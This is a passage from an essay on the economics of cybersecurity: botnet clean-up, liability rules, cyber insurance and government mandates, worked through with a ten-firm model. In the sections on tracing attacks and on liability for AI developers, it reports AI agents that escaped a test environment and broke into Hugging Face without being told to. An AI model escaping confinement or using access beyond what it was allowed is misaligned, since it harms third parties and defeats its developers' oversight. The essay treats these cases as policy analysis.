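A device can also be infected without appearing in the data. In the quarantine study, 34 of 220 customers reappeared in the data in the three weeks after the 14-day test period, and the researchers counted them all as still infected. Without those extra weeks of data, they would have overstated the clean-up rate. One of their several sensors was a darknet, a range of unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. It detected about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's network, while the outside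 feed that the provider relied on detected only about a tenth as many. The 92% success rate therefore applies only to infections that the provider knew about. Even if quarantine always worked, a provider with a poor feed would not reach most of its infected customers.

Studies that depend on volunteers are also biased toward well-prepared providers. The provider in the quarantine experiment already had a quarantine system and an abuse desk to run it, and was willing to let outsiders examine the results. A provider with neither would probably do worse if it were forced to start quarantining customers. Random assignment makes the comparison among that provider's customers fair, but the results may not apply to other providers.

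Ranking organisations also requires knowing which addresses belong to each one. The Asian experiment used WHOIS, the public register of internet resources. A paper accepted for WEIS 2026, by Yana Angelova, Aksel Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, checks how accurately WHOIS identifies organisations' systems. If WHOIS assigned a spamming machine to the wrong firm, the ranking would embarrass a careful firm instead of the one that should act.

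### Newer botnets and the effect of AI

Nearly all the data above date from 2005 to 2018, before attackers could automate their work with AI. The data can be used to test how owners and providers respond to incentives, but not what happens when attacks become cheap.

Botnets have grown since then. The attack by 13,000 devices that Cloudflare blocked in October 2024 reached 5.6 terabits per second. In the third quarter of 2025 the company blocked a 29.7-terabit-per-second attack from Aisuru, a botnet that it estimated had one to four million devices. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a botnet that spread between servers running Ray, a program for AI workloads, using code that a language model appeared to have written. This suggests that botnet builders use AI, but doesn't show how much money or time it saves them. Owners of infected servers lose expensive computing power,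 so they have more reason to act than owners of infected cameras.

Cheaper attacks alone should do little to change the behaviour of camera owners, so a wave of attacks on home devices probably won't correct itself. If automation made infection certain, raising p from 0.5 to 1, protection would be worth 5 to an owner but still cost 20. The same doubling made all ten firms invest in scenario A, but each stood to lose 1,000.

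Automation could make infections last longer. Recovery without notice was high partly because restarting a device removed Mirai, but by 2018 researchers had reported malware for such devices that survived a restart. If AI makes that kind of malware easy to write for many camera models, fewer owners will clean their devices by accident, and the gap in recovery between quarantined owners and those who get no notice should widen. Quarantine may also work less well, because restarting a device would no longer be enough. Repeating the 2017 experiment with a current botnet would show whether quarantine still leads to 92% recovery.

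Attackers could also give owners more reason to protect their cameras. If AI can search footage from millions of cameras for blackmail material, as Carlini and colleagues expect it to do with private messages, an owner's expected loss rises. In the example, protection is worth its cost once an infection costs the owner more than 40.

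## Using liability as the remedy

Quarantine made the owners of infected cameras bear a loss that would otherwise have fallen on strangers. Liability does the same through the courts by making whoever let the harm through pay the victim. A firm can therefore recover losses that reach it through others, but it must also pay for losses it passes on.

### The ten firms under liability

In the baseline, a firm whose nine partners are all unprotected expects to lose X = 183 through them. Protection is worth only 81.7 to it and costs 90, so nobody invests. Now suppose that firms receive full compensation for harm that reaches them through others. A firm that invests pays only the 90. A firm that does not invest still expects to lose pL = 100 to direct hits, for which no partner is liable. Investing is the better choice whenever its cost c is below pL, whatever the others do. At a cost of 90, the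 equilibrium in which nobody invests disappears, and the group's expected cost falls from about 2,650 to 900.

If victims recover only a share s of those losses, a firm invests when

c < p[L − (1 − s)X]

With the baseline numbers, s must exceed about 45%. The threshold is high because compensation goes to protected and unprotected firms alike, except that an unprotected firm cannot claim when a direct hit would have caused the loss anyway, which happens 10% of the time.

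The firm's own liability has a much stronger effect. In the bad equilibrium each firm expects to suffer 165 of harm through the others and, because the firms are identical, to cause 165 as well. By investing, it stops causing any. Adding this to the condition gives

c < p(L − X) + sX

and the share needed falls to about 4.5%. This assumes that firms that harm the same victim split the bill.

The rule for double hits also matters. If a firm could claim full compensation even when its own weakness would have caused the loss anyway, being unprotected would cost it only 81.7, and no amount of compensation alone would remove the bad equilibrium.

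Liability can also work where tipping cannot. In scenario C, where protection often fails, a firm that invests alone saves itself 35 and the other nine firms about 120 in total. No pledge will make it spend 90 to save 35, but if it had to pay for all the harm it adds, investing would save it about 155. But it must be liable for nearly half of that harm before investing is worthwhile, compared with about a twentieth in the baseline.

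### Who should pay

In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier lists four parties to a typical attack: the company that sold the flawed software, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network. The owner now bears the whole cost, and Schneier argues for dividing it. When an AI model writes the exploit, the model's developer is in much the same position as the author of the tool.

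Attackers are the obvious defendants, but they are often abroad or unknown. Unpatched users are easier to find, and only they can install the patch. For the camera owner, protection costs 20 and is worth 2.5, and going without it carries a 50% chance of an infection that does 60 of harm to strangers. Protection becomes worth buying if the owner has to pay for more than 58% of that harm. But if a flood of traffic from 13,000 devices did a million dollars of damage, each owner would owe about $77, far less than it costs to sue one. Software makers are few, can pay damages, and can write one patch for every user, but they cannot make users install it.

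### Negligence, strict liability and the patching deadline

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The two rules have the same effect in the baseline, because a protected firm doesn't harm others. They differ when protection is imperfect, as in scenario C, where a protected firm still harms others. Strict liability gives that firm a reason to look for further measures, such as dividing its network into segments. Under negligence it has no reason to do more once it meets the standard, because it then owes nothing. Legal scholars have argued over the choice for years with little sign of agreement, according to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024).

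Lam (2015) shows that combining two measures can produce the best outcome for society: the software firm pays for only part of the damage, and a regulator or court sets a minimum level of security.

A negligence rule needs an up-to-date standard of care, and AI is making old patching deadlines obsolete. Kevin Jones, Bayer's security chief, told a conference in June 2026 that firms normally allowed seven to ten days to test a patch and install it on internet-facing systems. Vendors had since told him that attackers now needed only six hours and 40 minutes after a patch came out, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports. India's national cyber response team now expects organisations to patch, within 12 hours, internet-facing flaws that attackers are exploiting. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners thinks such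 deadlines could lead large companies to rush out bad fixes.

A common legal test of reasonable care, which the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. If half of the year's risk arrives in one wave on day 4, the firm that patches on day 14 still has a 0.112 chance of a direct hit. If patching within 12 hours would remove this risk but cost another 150 a year, the firm would not do it voluntarily, because it would save only 112 in expected losses. If its chance of passing harm on is also 0.112, the faster schedule would save other firms up to another 112. A court that counts both savings would find that reasonable care now requires patching within 12 hours, but it would not if the extra cost were 300.

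A court that instead asks what other firms normally do would accept the 14-day schedule. The firm would then owe nothing for the harm it let through, and liability would give it no reason to speed up. Strict liability avoids this problem because nobody has to update a deadline. But it also makes firms pay for attacks that no affordable precaution would have stopped, which shifts the loss to them without preventing it.

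### Why charging the vendor can backfire

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies for making software safer. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the vendor pays some or all of users' costs of testing and installing patches. The third policy is a security standard that the vendor must meet during development.

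In one model of software liability, users decide whether to patch, and each one who doesn't raises the risk to everyone else. A vendor facing loss liability cannot change those decisions. It sometimes invests in better code, but it can also reduce its exposure by having fewer customers. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a summary of this research, reports that vendors tend to restrict use through pricing, and that loss liability mostly lowers social welfare.

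In a simplified example, fifty people value a program at 100 and another fifty value it at 60. Copies cost nothing to make. Attacks spread between users, so each user expects to lose 25 if all 100 people have the program and 12.5 if only 50 do, but buyers ignore these losses when deciding whether to buy. Without liability, the vendor charges 60 and sells to everyone. With full loss liability, it would earn 3,500 after compensation at that price, but 4,375 by charging 100 and selling only to the fifty who value the program most, so it raises its price. The program's total value to society, after losses, falls from 5,500 to 4,375, and nobody's security habits have improved.

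August and Tunca found that once vendors have had time to invest in security, the best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are and how much patching costs users.

| | Patching is cheap for users | Patching is expensive for users |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-day attacks are rare** | A security standard can beat both kinds of liability | The same |
| **Zero-day attacks are common** | The vendor should pay part of patching costs | Neither kind of liability works well |

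A vendor can check whether customers keep their software up to date, so it can pay part of their patching cost by giving a discount to those who do. *Security Patch Management*, a model of one vendor and one customer, finds that losses also depend on timing and are lowest when the vendor's release dates match the customer's update dates.

August and Tunca wrote before AI could turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Now that it can, a firm that needs ten days to install a patch is almost as exposed as it would be to a zero-day attack. The number of patches is also rising, so many firms are probably moving towards the bottom right of the table. Automatic updates would move them to the left by reducing the cost of patching.

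### How liability fails

The share that victims recover depends on whether they can trace the harm, whether the defendant can pay and whether a contract blocks the claim. Suppose victims trace harm to a firm 30% of the time, the firm can pay half of what it owes, and contracts block half of all claims. Victims then recover 7.5%, which is enough to remove the bad equilibrium in the baseline but far too little in scenario C. If tracing succeeds only 10% of the time, they recover 2.5%, and the bad equilibrium returns in the baseline too.

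Kunreuther and Heal doubted that liability would work for airlines, because after an explosion it would be hard to tell whose bag had held the bomb. In 2002 they knew of no case in which a court had made someone pay for another's loss for failing to invest in protection. They also cite a New York ruling that a person who negligently starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the first building but not to the owners of buildings the fire spreads to. Such a rule excludes losses that spread from one party to others, which are the losses that make security interdependent.

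Automation probably makes attacks harder to trace, though not in every case. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Anthropic found out about some of its agents' intrusions only months later, when it searched old logs. Both companies had logs, and an attacker who uses a model through its developer's servers also leaves records there that could help a victim. But an attacker who downloads a model and runs it on hijacked machines leaves no records with the developer, and can vary the method at each victim so that the attacks look unrelated.

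Defendants' limited assets matter most when an attack spreads to many victims. If a firm with assets of 2,000 lets an intruder into all nine partners and each loses 1,000, it can pay at most 22% of the 9,000 it owes. Once its liability exceeds its assets, it pays nothing more for further harm.

Compensation can also make victims careless. Suppose a customer has protected itself against direct attacks but faces a 12% chance of losing 1,000 through its unprotected supplier. Backups costing 40 would halve the loss, reducing its expected value from 120 to 60. If the supplier compensates the customer for all its losses, the customer has no reason to buy backups, and the total expected cost is 120 instead of 100. The customer buys them only if it recovers less than a third of its losses, or if courts reduce payments to victims who took no precautions.

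### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even without proof of fault. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

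Several of the directive's rules address the failures described above. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its connection to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer. The recitals, the directive's introductory explanatory text, add that a security vulnerability can be a defect, and that a hacker's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the version published by the Council of the EU, they also say that a victim who negligently failed to install an update may lose some or all of the compensation.

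Manufacturers are also liable for damage caused by missing security updates while the software remains under their control, although the directive does not itself require them to supply updates. A product that breaks mandatory safety rules is presumed defective, which links the directive to the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Freshfields says that guidance from the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency on when manufacturers must fix a known flaw immediately may matter in court.

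None of the ten firms could use these rules against another, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A person who loses family photographs through a flaw in a home storage device may have a claim, but a company knocked offline by a botnet of cameras does not. The directive doesn't make the owner of an unpatched camera pay anyone either. It gives makers of consumer products a reason to improve them, but leaves harm between firms to other laws.

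Member states also have to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

### The United States

In the United States, the company that suffered the breach usually faces the lawsuits. Surnow's *Who Pays?* gives the example of Equifax, which paid between $575 million and $700 million in settlements. This liability raises L, the firm's own loss from a breach. In the baseline, an 11% increase in L is enough to make every firm invest, whatever the others do. Firms also face legal risk for slow patching. Jones Day's *The Evolution of Legal Risks Pertaining to Patch Management and Vulnerability Management* (2021)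 describes liability over unpatched software as "no longer theoretical".

Software makers face much less risk. Since about the mid-1990s, US courts have let them use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for flaws (The New Republic, *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*). SolarWinds escaped liability for the 2020 attack that spread to its customers through its software. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for shifting liability to companies that fail to take reasonable precautions (quoted in Woods, 2023, *Lemons and Liability*). Surnow finds that the government did not pursue this consistently and sees no clear precedent for holding software providers liable.

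### Liability for AI developers

Existing law does not make clear whether AI developers must pay for attacks by their models. In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models under test escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against further intrusions rather than money, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*,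 describes a debate over whether to use the federal anti-hacking law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation.

Strict liability is gaining support. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay when it hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. Porcaro would apply the similar American doctrine for ultrahazardous activities. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while centre-right members think the EU's AI Act is enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

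The case for strict liability is strongest when a developer's own agent attacks someone without being told to. The developer chose the test, controls the confinement and keeps the logs, and nobody else could have prevented the harm as cheaply. The victim could have been better protected, but a rule that reduces payments to careless victims can account for that.

Misuse by a criminal is harder to judge, because the developer is then one of several parties who could have prevented the attack. Surnow compares this case to that of gun manufacturers, who are generally immune in the United States unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. A developer's safeguards lower p for thousands of firms, but the developer gets little of that benefit, so liability has an externality to correct. But the developer may respond as August and Tunca's vendor does, by restricting use. Defenders need the same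 abilities as attackers to find flaws in their own systems, and security researchers already complain that safeguards have made public models nearly useless for their work.

Attackers can also switch to models whose developers courts cannot reach. If downloadable models trail the best ones by four to seven months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimates, liability for the leading developers would delay many attacks by about that long. The delay could still be worthwhile if firms used it to patch their systems. Extending liability to the developers of downloadable models would partly address this problem, but Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner. Their victims could claim only from the developer, if they could identify the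 model, or from firms whose unprotected systems the agents had passed through.

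## Using insurance as the remedy

In the ten-firm baseline, the discount insurers offer clients who protect themselves is too small to make firms secure. People often expect such discounts to work because insurers lose money when an intruder harms a client.

### One insurer or many

A fair premium equals the losses the insurer expects to pay. If none of the ten firms has protection, the fair premium for full cover is 265. A firm that protected itself alone would pay 183, because harm could still reach it through the other nine. The discount, p(L − X), is about 82, the same amount that protection was worth to the firm without insurance. Protection costs 90, so the firm stays unprotected and buys the more expensive policy. If all ten firms have protection, the fair premium is zero and a firm that dropped its protection would pay 100, so none does. Competing insurers therefore leave both equilibria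 in place.

Suppose one insurer covers all ten firms. It expects to pay about 2,650 in claims if none has protection, while protecting all of them would cost 900, or 90 each. Even if only one firm buys protection, expected claims fall by 232, of which 82 comes from that firm and 150 from the other nine combined. Any discount between 90 and 232 would persuade the firm to buy protection and still save the insurer money.

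Kunreuther and Heal trace the problem to how insurance contracts work. An airline's insurer pays for that airline's losses, whoever caused them, so a careless airline's insurer has no stake in the damage the airline causes to others. A monopoly insurer or a social insurance programme would have a stake in that damage.

In the baseline, an insurer with only two of the ten firms as clients could gain by getting one to protect itself. It would save 82 on that client's claims and 17 on the other's, together slightly more than the 90 that protection costs. But a rival could then offer the second client a premium 17 lower, because its risk has fallen, and the first insurer would have to match the offer. It would then lose the gain that would have funded the first client's discount. In scenario C, where protection often fails, an insurer would need six of the ten firms as clients even without a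 rival.

### What the models find

Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, works out how a single insurer should set its prices when protection costs some clients more than others. Everyone must buy full cover, and the state limits the insurer's profit because customers who cannot leave would otherwise have to pay whatever it charged. The insurer adds a penalty to the fair premium for clients without protection and can charge the others less. It does not need to know what protection costs each client, because protected clients will prove they have protection to get the lower price. For the ten firms, a penalty of 10 makes the gap between the two premiums at least 92, so every firm buys protection and nobody pays the penalty.

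Hofmann's evidence comes from Switzerland, where 19 of the 26 cantons require house owners to insure against fire and natural disasters with a cantonal monopoly. Earlier studies found that claims were lower and spending on prevention was higher there than in the seven cantons with private insurers. This supports the theory, but house insurers do not face an opponent who changes methods every few months.

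Fair insurance can also make matters worse, as Bolot and Lelarge (2008) show in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security* for firms that dislike risk. Suppose an uninsured firm would pay 405 to escape the risk it faces without protection and 300 to escape the risk that remains with it. Protection is worth 105 to this firm, so it pays the price of 90 even if no other firm does. If it can buy full cover for 265 without protection or 183 with it, protection saves it only 82, which is less than the price, so it no longer buys protection when no other firm does. Insurance has then created a bad equilibrium, in which no firm buys protection, that did not exist before. Bolot and Lelarge, like Hofmann, would charge unprotected clients a penalty and give protected ones a rebate.

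Competing insurers have difficulty using insurance to improve security. In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, Shetty and colleagues first assume that insurers cannot see how careful their clients are. Insured clients then have less reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. In most cases no market forms, and where one does, policies cover only a small part of the damage. Shetty and colleagues then assume that insurers can see how careful their clients are and write the required level of security into each contract. Users are better off, but the network is still usually less secure than it would be without insurance.

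*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) shows how a profit-seeking insurer can improve security without compulsion. The insurer first screens each applicant, for example by measuring its security from the internet. Insurance still lowers the security effort of a client with no connections to others, however accurate the screening. But when two clients are connected, the insurer can require both to do more and charge each for the assurance that the other will. Khalili and his co-authors call this selling commitment.

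Such a commitment could be worth up to 101 per firm in Scenario C, where each firm expects to lose 654 if none has protection but has a total cost of 553 if all ten do. An insurer could charge each firm up to that amount for arranging the change. But a firm that expects the other nine to join anyway would face a cost of only about 510 if it stayed out and unprotected. The insurer must therefore be able to cancel the whole arrangement if any firm refuses, or the state must make joining compulsory.

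| Model | Insurer | What it knows about clients' security | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann | One, compulsory, with limited profit | Clients prove it | Reaches the best level for the group |
| Bolot and Lelarge | Charges fair premiums | Whether clients have protection | Falls |
| Bolot and Lelarge | Adds penalties and rebates | Whether clients have protection | Can rise |
| Shetty and colleagues | Many, competing | Nothing, or everything | Usually falls, if a market forms |
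| Khalili and colleagues | One, voluntary, seeking profit | What screening reveals | Falls for a single client, can rise for connected ones |

### Whether insurers' requirements reduce claims

Woods and Simpson (2018) cite evidence that firms need adequate security to get cyber insurance and may get discounts for adopting measures the insurer chooses. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, their paper, simulates how pooled claims data would affect investment, so it does not show whether those measures reduce claims.

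The insurer Cowbell reports that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays, rose 45% in 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness*, 2026). Yet the average payment fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell attributes the fall to better negotiation and claims handling, and to clients having response plans and sound backups. Without a comparison with similar uninsured firms, it is unclear how much of the fall is due to insurance.

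*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 ransomware attacks on organisations, most of them from Dutch police records, and finds that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. An insurer that gets its clients to keep such backups should therefore pay fewer ransoms. But backups do little to stop an intruder from moving on to a client's partners. A competing insurer has much more reason to demand measures that limit its own client's loss than measures that protect everyone else.

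Insurers also learn little from a client's claims. In the bad equilibrium, an unprotected firm has a 40% chance of going three years without a loss, and a firm that protects itself alone has a 55% chance. A clean record hardly distinguishes the two, so the insurer has to inspect the firm's security directly. An inspection at the annual renewal is also a poor guide to whether, six months later, the firm will install an urgent patch within days.

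Existing requirements may not suit newer risks. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally found standard security measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that finding because her company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. Incidents in which a firm's own AI fails also differ from attacks that use AI.

### Ransomware cover

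Critics accuse insurers of encouraging ransomware by paying ransoms. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, WEIS 2026) finds that the effect depends on what the policy covers and whether the attacker can read it.

Suppose a victim loses 1,000 if it refuses to pay, and the attacker can sell the stolen data for 200. An uninsured victim will pay up to 1,000, so the attacker demands 1,000. If a policy pays 500 towards a ransom and nothing for other losses, the attacker demands 1,500. The victim is no better off, and the attacker takes the whole 500. If the policy instead covers the full 1,000 of damage from refusing, and no ransom, the victim has no reason to pay, and the attacker gets only the 200 from selling the data. In the model, an insurer whose contracts attackers can see therefore covers the damage in full, and ransom demands fall.

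When attackers cannot see the policy and have to guess, insurance can raise the ransoms paid by firms short of cash. A victim with 300 in the bank can pay no more than 300 without insurance, but may be able to pay 1,000 with it. If cash is tight enough, this can leave firms worse off than if nobody sold insurance. Perdikakis finds that a legal cap on ransom cover can prevent that outcome while leaving firms insured against the damage itself.

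The Dutch data come closer to the unfavourable case. *Ransomware Economics*, an earlier paper on these attacks by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, found that insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much as others but did not pay more often, according to the University of Twente. The 2025 study again found no effect on how often victims paid, but insured victims got smaller discounts from the attackers. Firms with more to lose probably buy more insurance, which could explain part of the difference. Perdikakis notes that sophisticated groups search a victim's network for its policy, so what they find may be mostly ransom cover. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, based on 65 interviews with professionals, likewise identifies ways insurance can encourage payment and ways it can discourage it.

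Larger ransoms also affect uninsured firms, because the break-even success rate of a mass attack is inversely proportional to the attacker's gain. If every victim paid 2.8 times as much, the rate in the mass-attack example would drop from 0.15% to about 0.05%, and attackers could profit from groups of firms that were previously too well protected to be worth attacking. Perdikakis's model omits this effect by assuming that insurance does not change the chance of an attack.

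### Losses that strike many clients at once

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay 1 million and will almost never pay more than 1.1 million. If all the clients share one flaw, and an attack through it hits them all in one year out of ten, the average is the same, but in that year the insurer owes 10 million, ten times its annual income from fair premiums. Unless it has enough in reserve or has bought insurance of its own, it goes bankrupt. Bolot and Lelarge cite Rainer Böhme's argument that correlated claims among users with identical systems could keep a cyber-insurance industry from developing.

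Automation could make it more common for many of an insurer's clients to suffer losses in the same year, since campaigns like the one against PaperCut's software can reach many clients before they patch. Clients that rely on the same AI supplier also share a weakness.

Correlated losses also undermine the case for one insurer. An insurer that covers all ten connected firms has the strongest reason to stop harm from spreading among them, but it has to pay all the claims if the harm spreads anyway. Covering one firm in each of ten unrelated groups would keep its claims steadier. It would then have no reason to care what harm its clients pass on. Insurers' usual way of managing risk therefore leaves the externality in place, and a monopoly over a connected group would probably need backing from the state or a large reinsurer.

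### Exclusions and prices in 2026

Insurers can also refuse to cover the losses they fear most. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The exclusion keeps insurers solvent, but it removes cover for some of the attacks that spread furthest. It also requires someone to work out who was behind the attack, which AI may make harder, so a firm may not know for months whether it is covered.

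Insurers are also excluding AI from more policies. Kenneally thinks they are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation read the policy documents that insurers file with US regulators. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), they found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most have not taken a position. When a policy does not mention AI, the insurer has taken on a risk without pricing it, and the client cannot be sure the insurer will pay. These exclusions mostly concern a firm's own use of AI, so whether one applies to an attack by somebody else's AI depends on its wording.

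Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reports that cyber insurance premiums were still falling in October, even though JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said that AI has raised cyber risk tenfold. Insurers may expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Sclafane (2026), in *Mythos Myths*, reports that Jim Williamson, who runs an insurance company, thinks defenders have the advantage. Insurers may also be competing for market share, or relying on claims from before the newest models. Falling premiums alone don't show which explanation is right.

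Outdated premiums weaken the incentive to invest. In scenario A, every uninsured firm buys protection. Suppose insurers offer full cover but still set prices as if the chance of a direct hit were 0.1 rather than 0.2. A firm would then get a discount of only 82 for protecting itself, so it stays unprotected. Until insurers update their premiums, underpriced insurance brings back the bad equilibrium that more frequent attacks had removed.

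### When insurers act as regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out conditions under which insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. First, something other than insurance must already be making firms careless. For example, a firm may have too few assets to pay for the harm it could do, expect a government bailout, or be too optimistic about rare disasters. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to correct this by pricing each client's risk, monitoring clients, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Trout thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because customers already punish firms for unsafe products.

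A firm with assets of 2,000 that could owe its partners 9,000 meets the first condition. An insurer that covers the full 9,000 has to account for that liability in the premium, so the firm again has a reason to avoid the harm. This works only if the firm is legally liable and has to buy the insurance, because a firm with little to lose would rather go without.

The second condition is harder to meet. Trout lists novel, fast-changing and concentrated losses among the factors that affect how well insurers do, and losses from automated attacks may be all three. Sceptics also point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that insurers can cut their own costs by shifting losses to clients or victims instead of preventing them. For companies developing the most advanced AI, Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate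 for catastrophic risks, ideally with a single specialised insurer owned by its clients. This resembles Hofmann's monopoly, and a connected group of ten firms could set up something similar. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

Defenders of insurance can reply that insurers at least price risk and share what they know. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that insurers pool their data through shared rating bureaus and adjust each client's premium to its record, so clients learn which precautions are worth the money. This would help a firm in scenario A that still believes its risk is 0.1, as long as the insurer has a more accurate estimate, but it would not help the baseline firms, which already know that protection costs more than it saves them.

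Insurers could also help settle whether firms are in scenario A or scenario C by comparing the claims of clients who patch quickly with those of clients who patch slowly. But most insurers do not yet have a way to track the part AI plays in losses. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that Allianz finds businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI does not appear among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz attributes this to insurers recording AI losses under other headings.

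## Using mandates, subsidies and shared defence

Courts and insurers change what a breach costs a firm, while a government can act on protection directly by requiring firms to buy it, paying them to buy it, or providing something that protects everyone. The right choice depends on why firms go without protection. If it would be worth buying once enough other firms had it, a temporary mandate or subsidy is enough. If it is never worth the price to the firm that buys it but is worth it to the group, the mandate or subsidy has to be permanent. If one piece of work can protect every firm, such as a fix to a shared program, somebody should do it once for all of them.

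### What it costs to move the ten firms

In the baseline, a government that orders any five firms to invest tips the other five into investing too, and once all ten have invested, the first five would keep their protection without the order. A firm that obeys alone is 8.3 worse off, so an expected fine slightly above 8.3 is enough to enforce the order. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 83.

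The government could instead pay every firm 8.3, which makes investing worthwhile whatever the others do and costs 83 in total. Paying the firms one after another costs less, because each firm that invests makes protection more valuable to the next. The first five firms receive 8.3, 6.5, 4.6, 2.6 and 0.6, about 23 in total, and the last five need no subsidy.

A guarantee might cost the government nothing. The government promises to cover the shortfall of any firm that invests if too few others invest. Investing is then safe, so all ten firms do it and the government pays nothing. The most it could owe is about 14, if exactly three firms invested. The guarantee works only if the firms believe the promise and the government can check who has invested.

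| | Baseline | Scenario B (easy spread) | Scenario C (protection often fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms to order | 5, until the rest follow | 1, until the rest follow | All 10, permanently |
| Flat payment to all ten | 83, once | 35, once | 554 a year |
| Payments to one firm after another | 23, once | 3.5, once | 486, then 412 a year |
| Group's gain per year | 1,750 | 5,640 | 1,010 |

In scenario C, protection costs each firm 90 but is worth only 35 to 49 to the firm that buys it, so firms would drop it as soon as a government order lapsed. An order covering all ten firms is still worthwhile, because the first firm to invest saves the group 155 and the last saves it 230. It would not be worthwhile if protection cost more than 191 per firm. It would also not be worthwhile if protection stopped only a fifth of direct hits instead of two-fifths, because the ten firms would then spend 900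 to save about 860.

Costs also differ between firms, which a uniform mandate doesn't take into account. When nine baseline firms have protection, the tenth firm's protection is worth 100 to itself and 200 to the others combined. The tenth firm should invest if its cost is below 300, but it will volunteer only if its cost is below 100. A mandate without exemptions would also force a firm whose cost is 500 to invest. A subsidy of 200 would lead exactly the firms with costs below 300 to invest, without the government having to know anyone's costs, but it would also go to firms that would have invested without it.

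Where firms free-ride, ordering a few of them to invest may not increase the number that do. Suppose protection costs 150 and blocks all harm, as a patch does against a worm. Without a mandate, seven of the ten firms buy it and three rely on them. If the government orders any five firms to buy it, only two of the other five will, and the total is still seven. The order adds protection only if it covers at least eight firms, and eight is also the best number for the group.

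### Required patches, rebates and taxes

In *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), August and Tunca studied how to get people to install patches. In their model, a patch protects its user completely, and each unpatched user raises the risk to the other unpatched users. They compared four policies: leaving users alone, requiring everyone to patch, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the software.

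In a simplified example, fifty people value a free program at 100 and another fifty value it at 5. Patching costs 20. For every unpatched copy in use, an unpatched user expects to lose 0.3% of the value they place on the program. With no policy, the low-value users never patch, and the high-value users patch only until about 67 copies remain unpatched. The program's total value, after losses and patching costs, is 4,200. If patching is compulsory, the low-value users stop using the program and the total falls to 4,000. A rebate of 10 for patching leads all the high-value users to patch and raises the total to about 4,210. A tax of 5 drives the low-value users away. The risk to the remaining users is then too low for patching to be worthwhile, and the total is 4,250.

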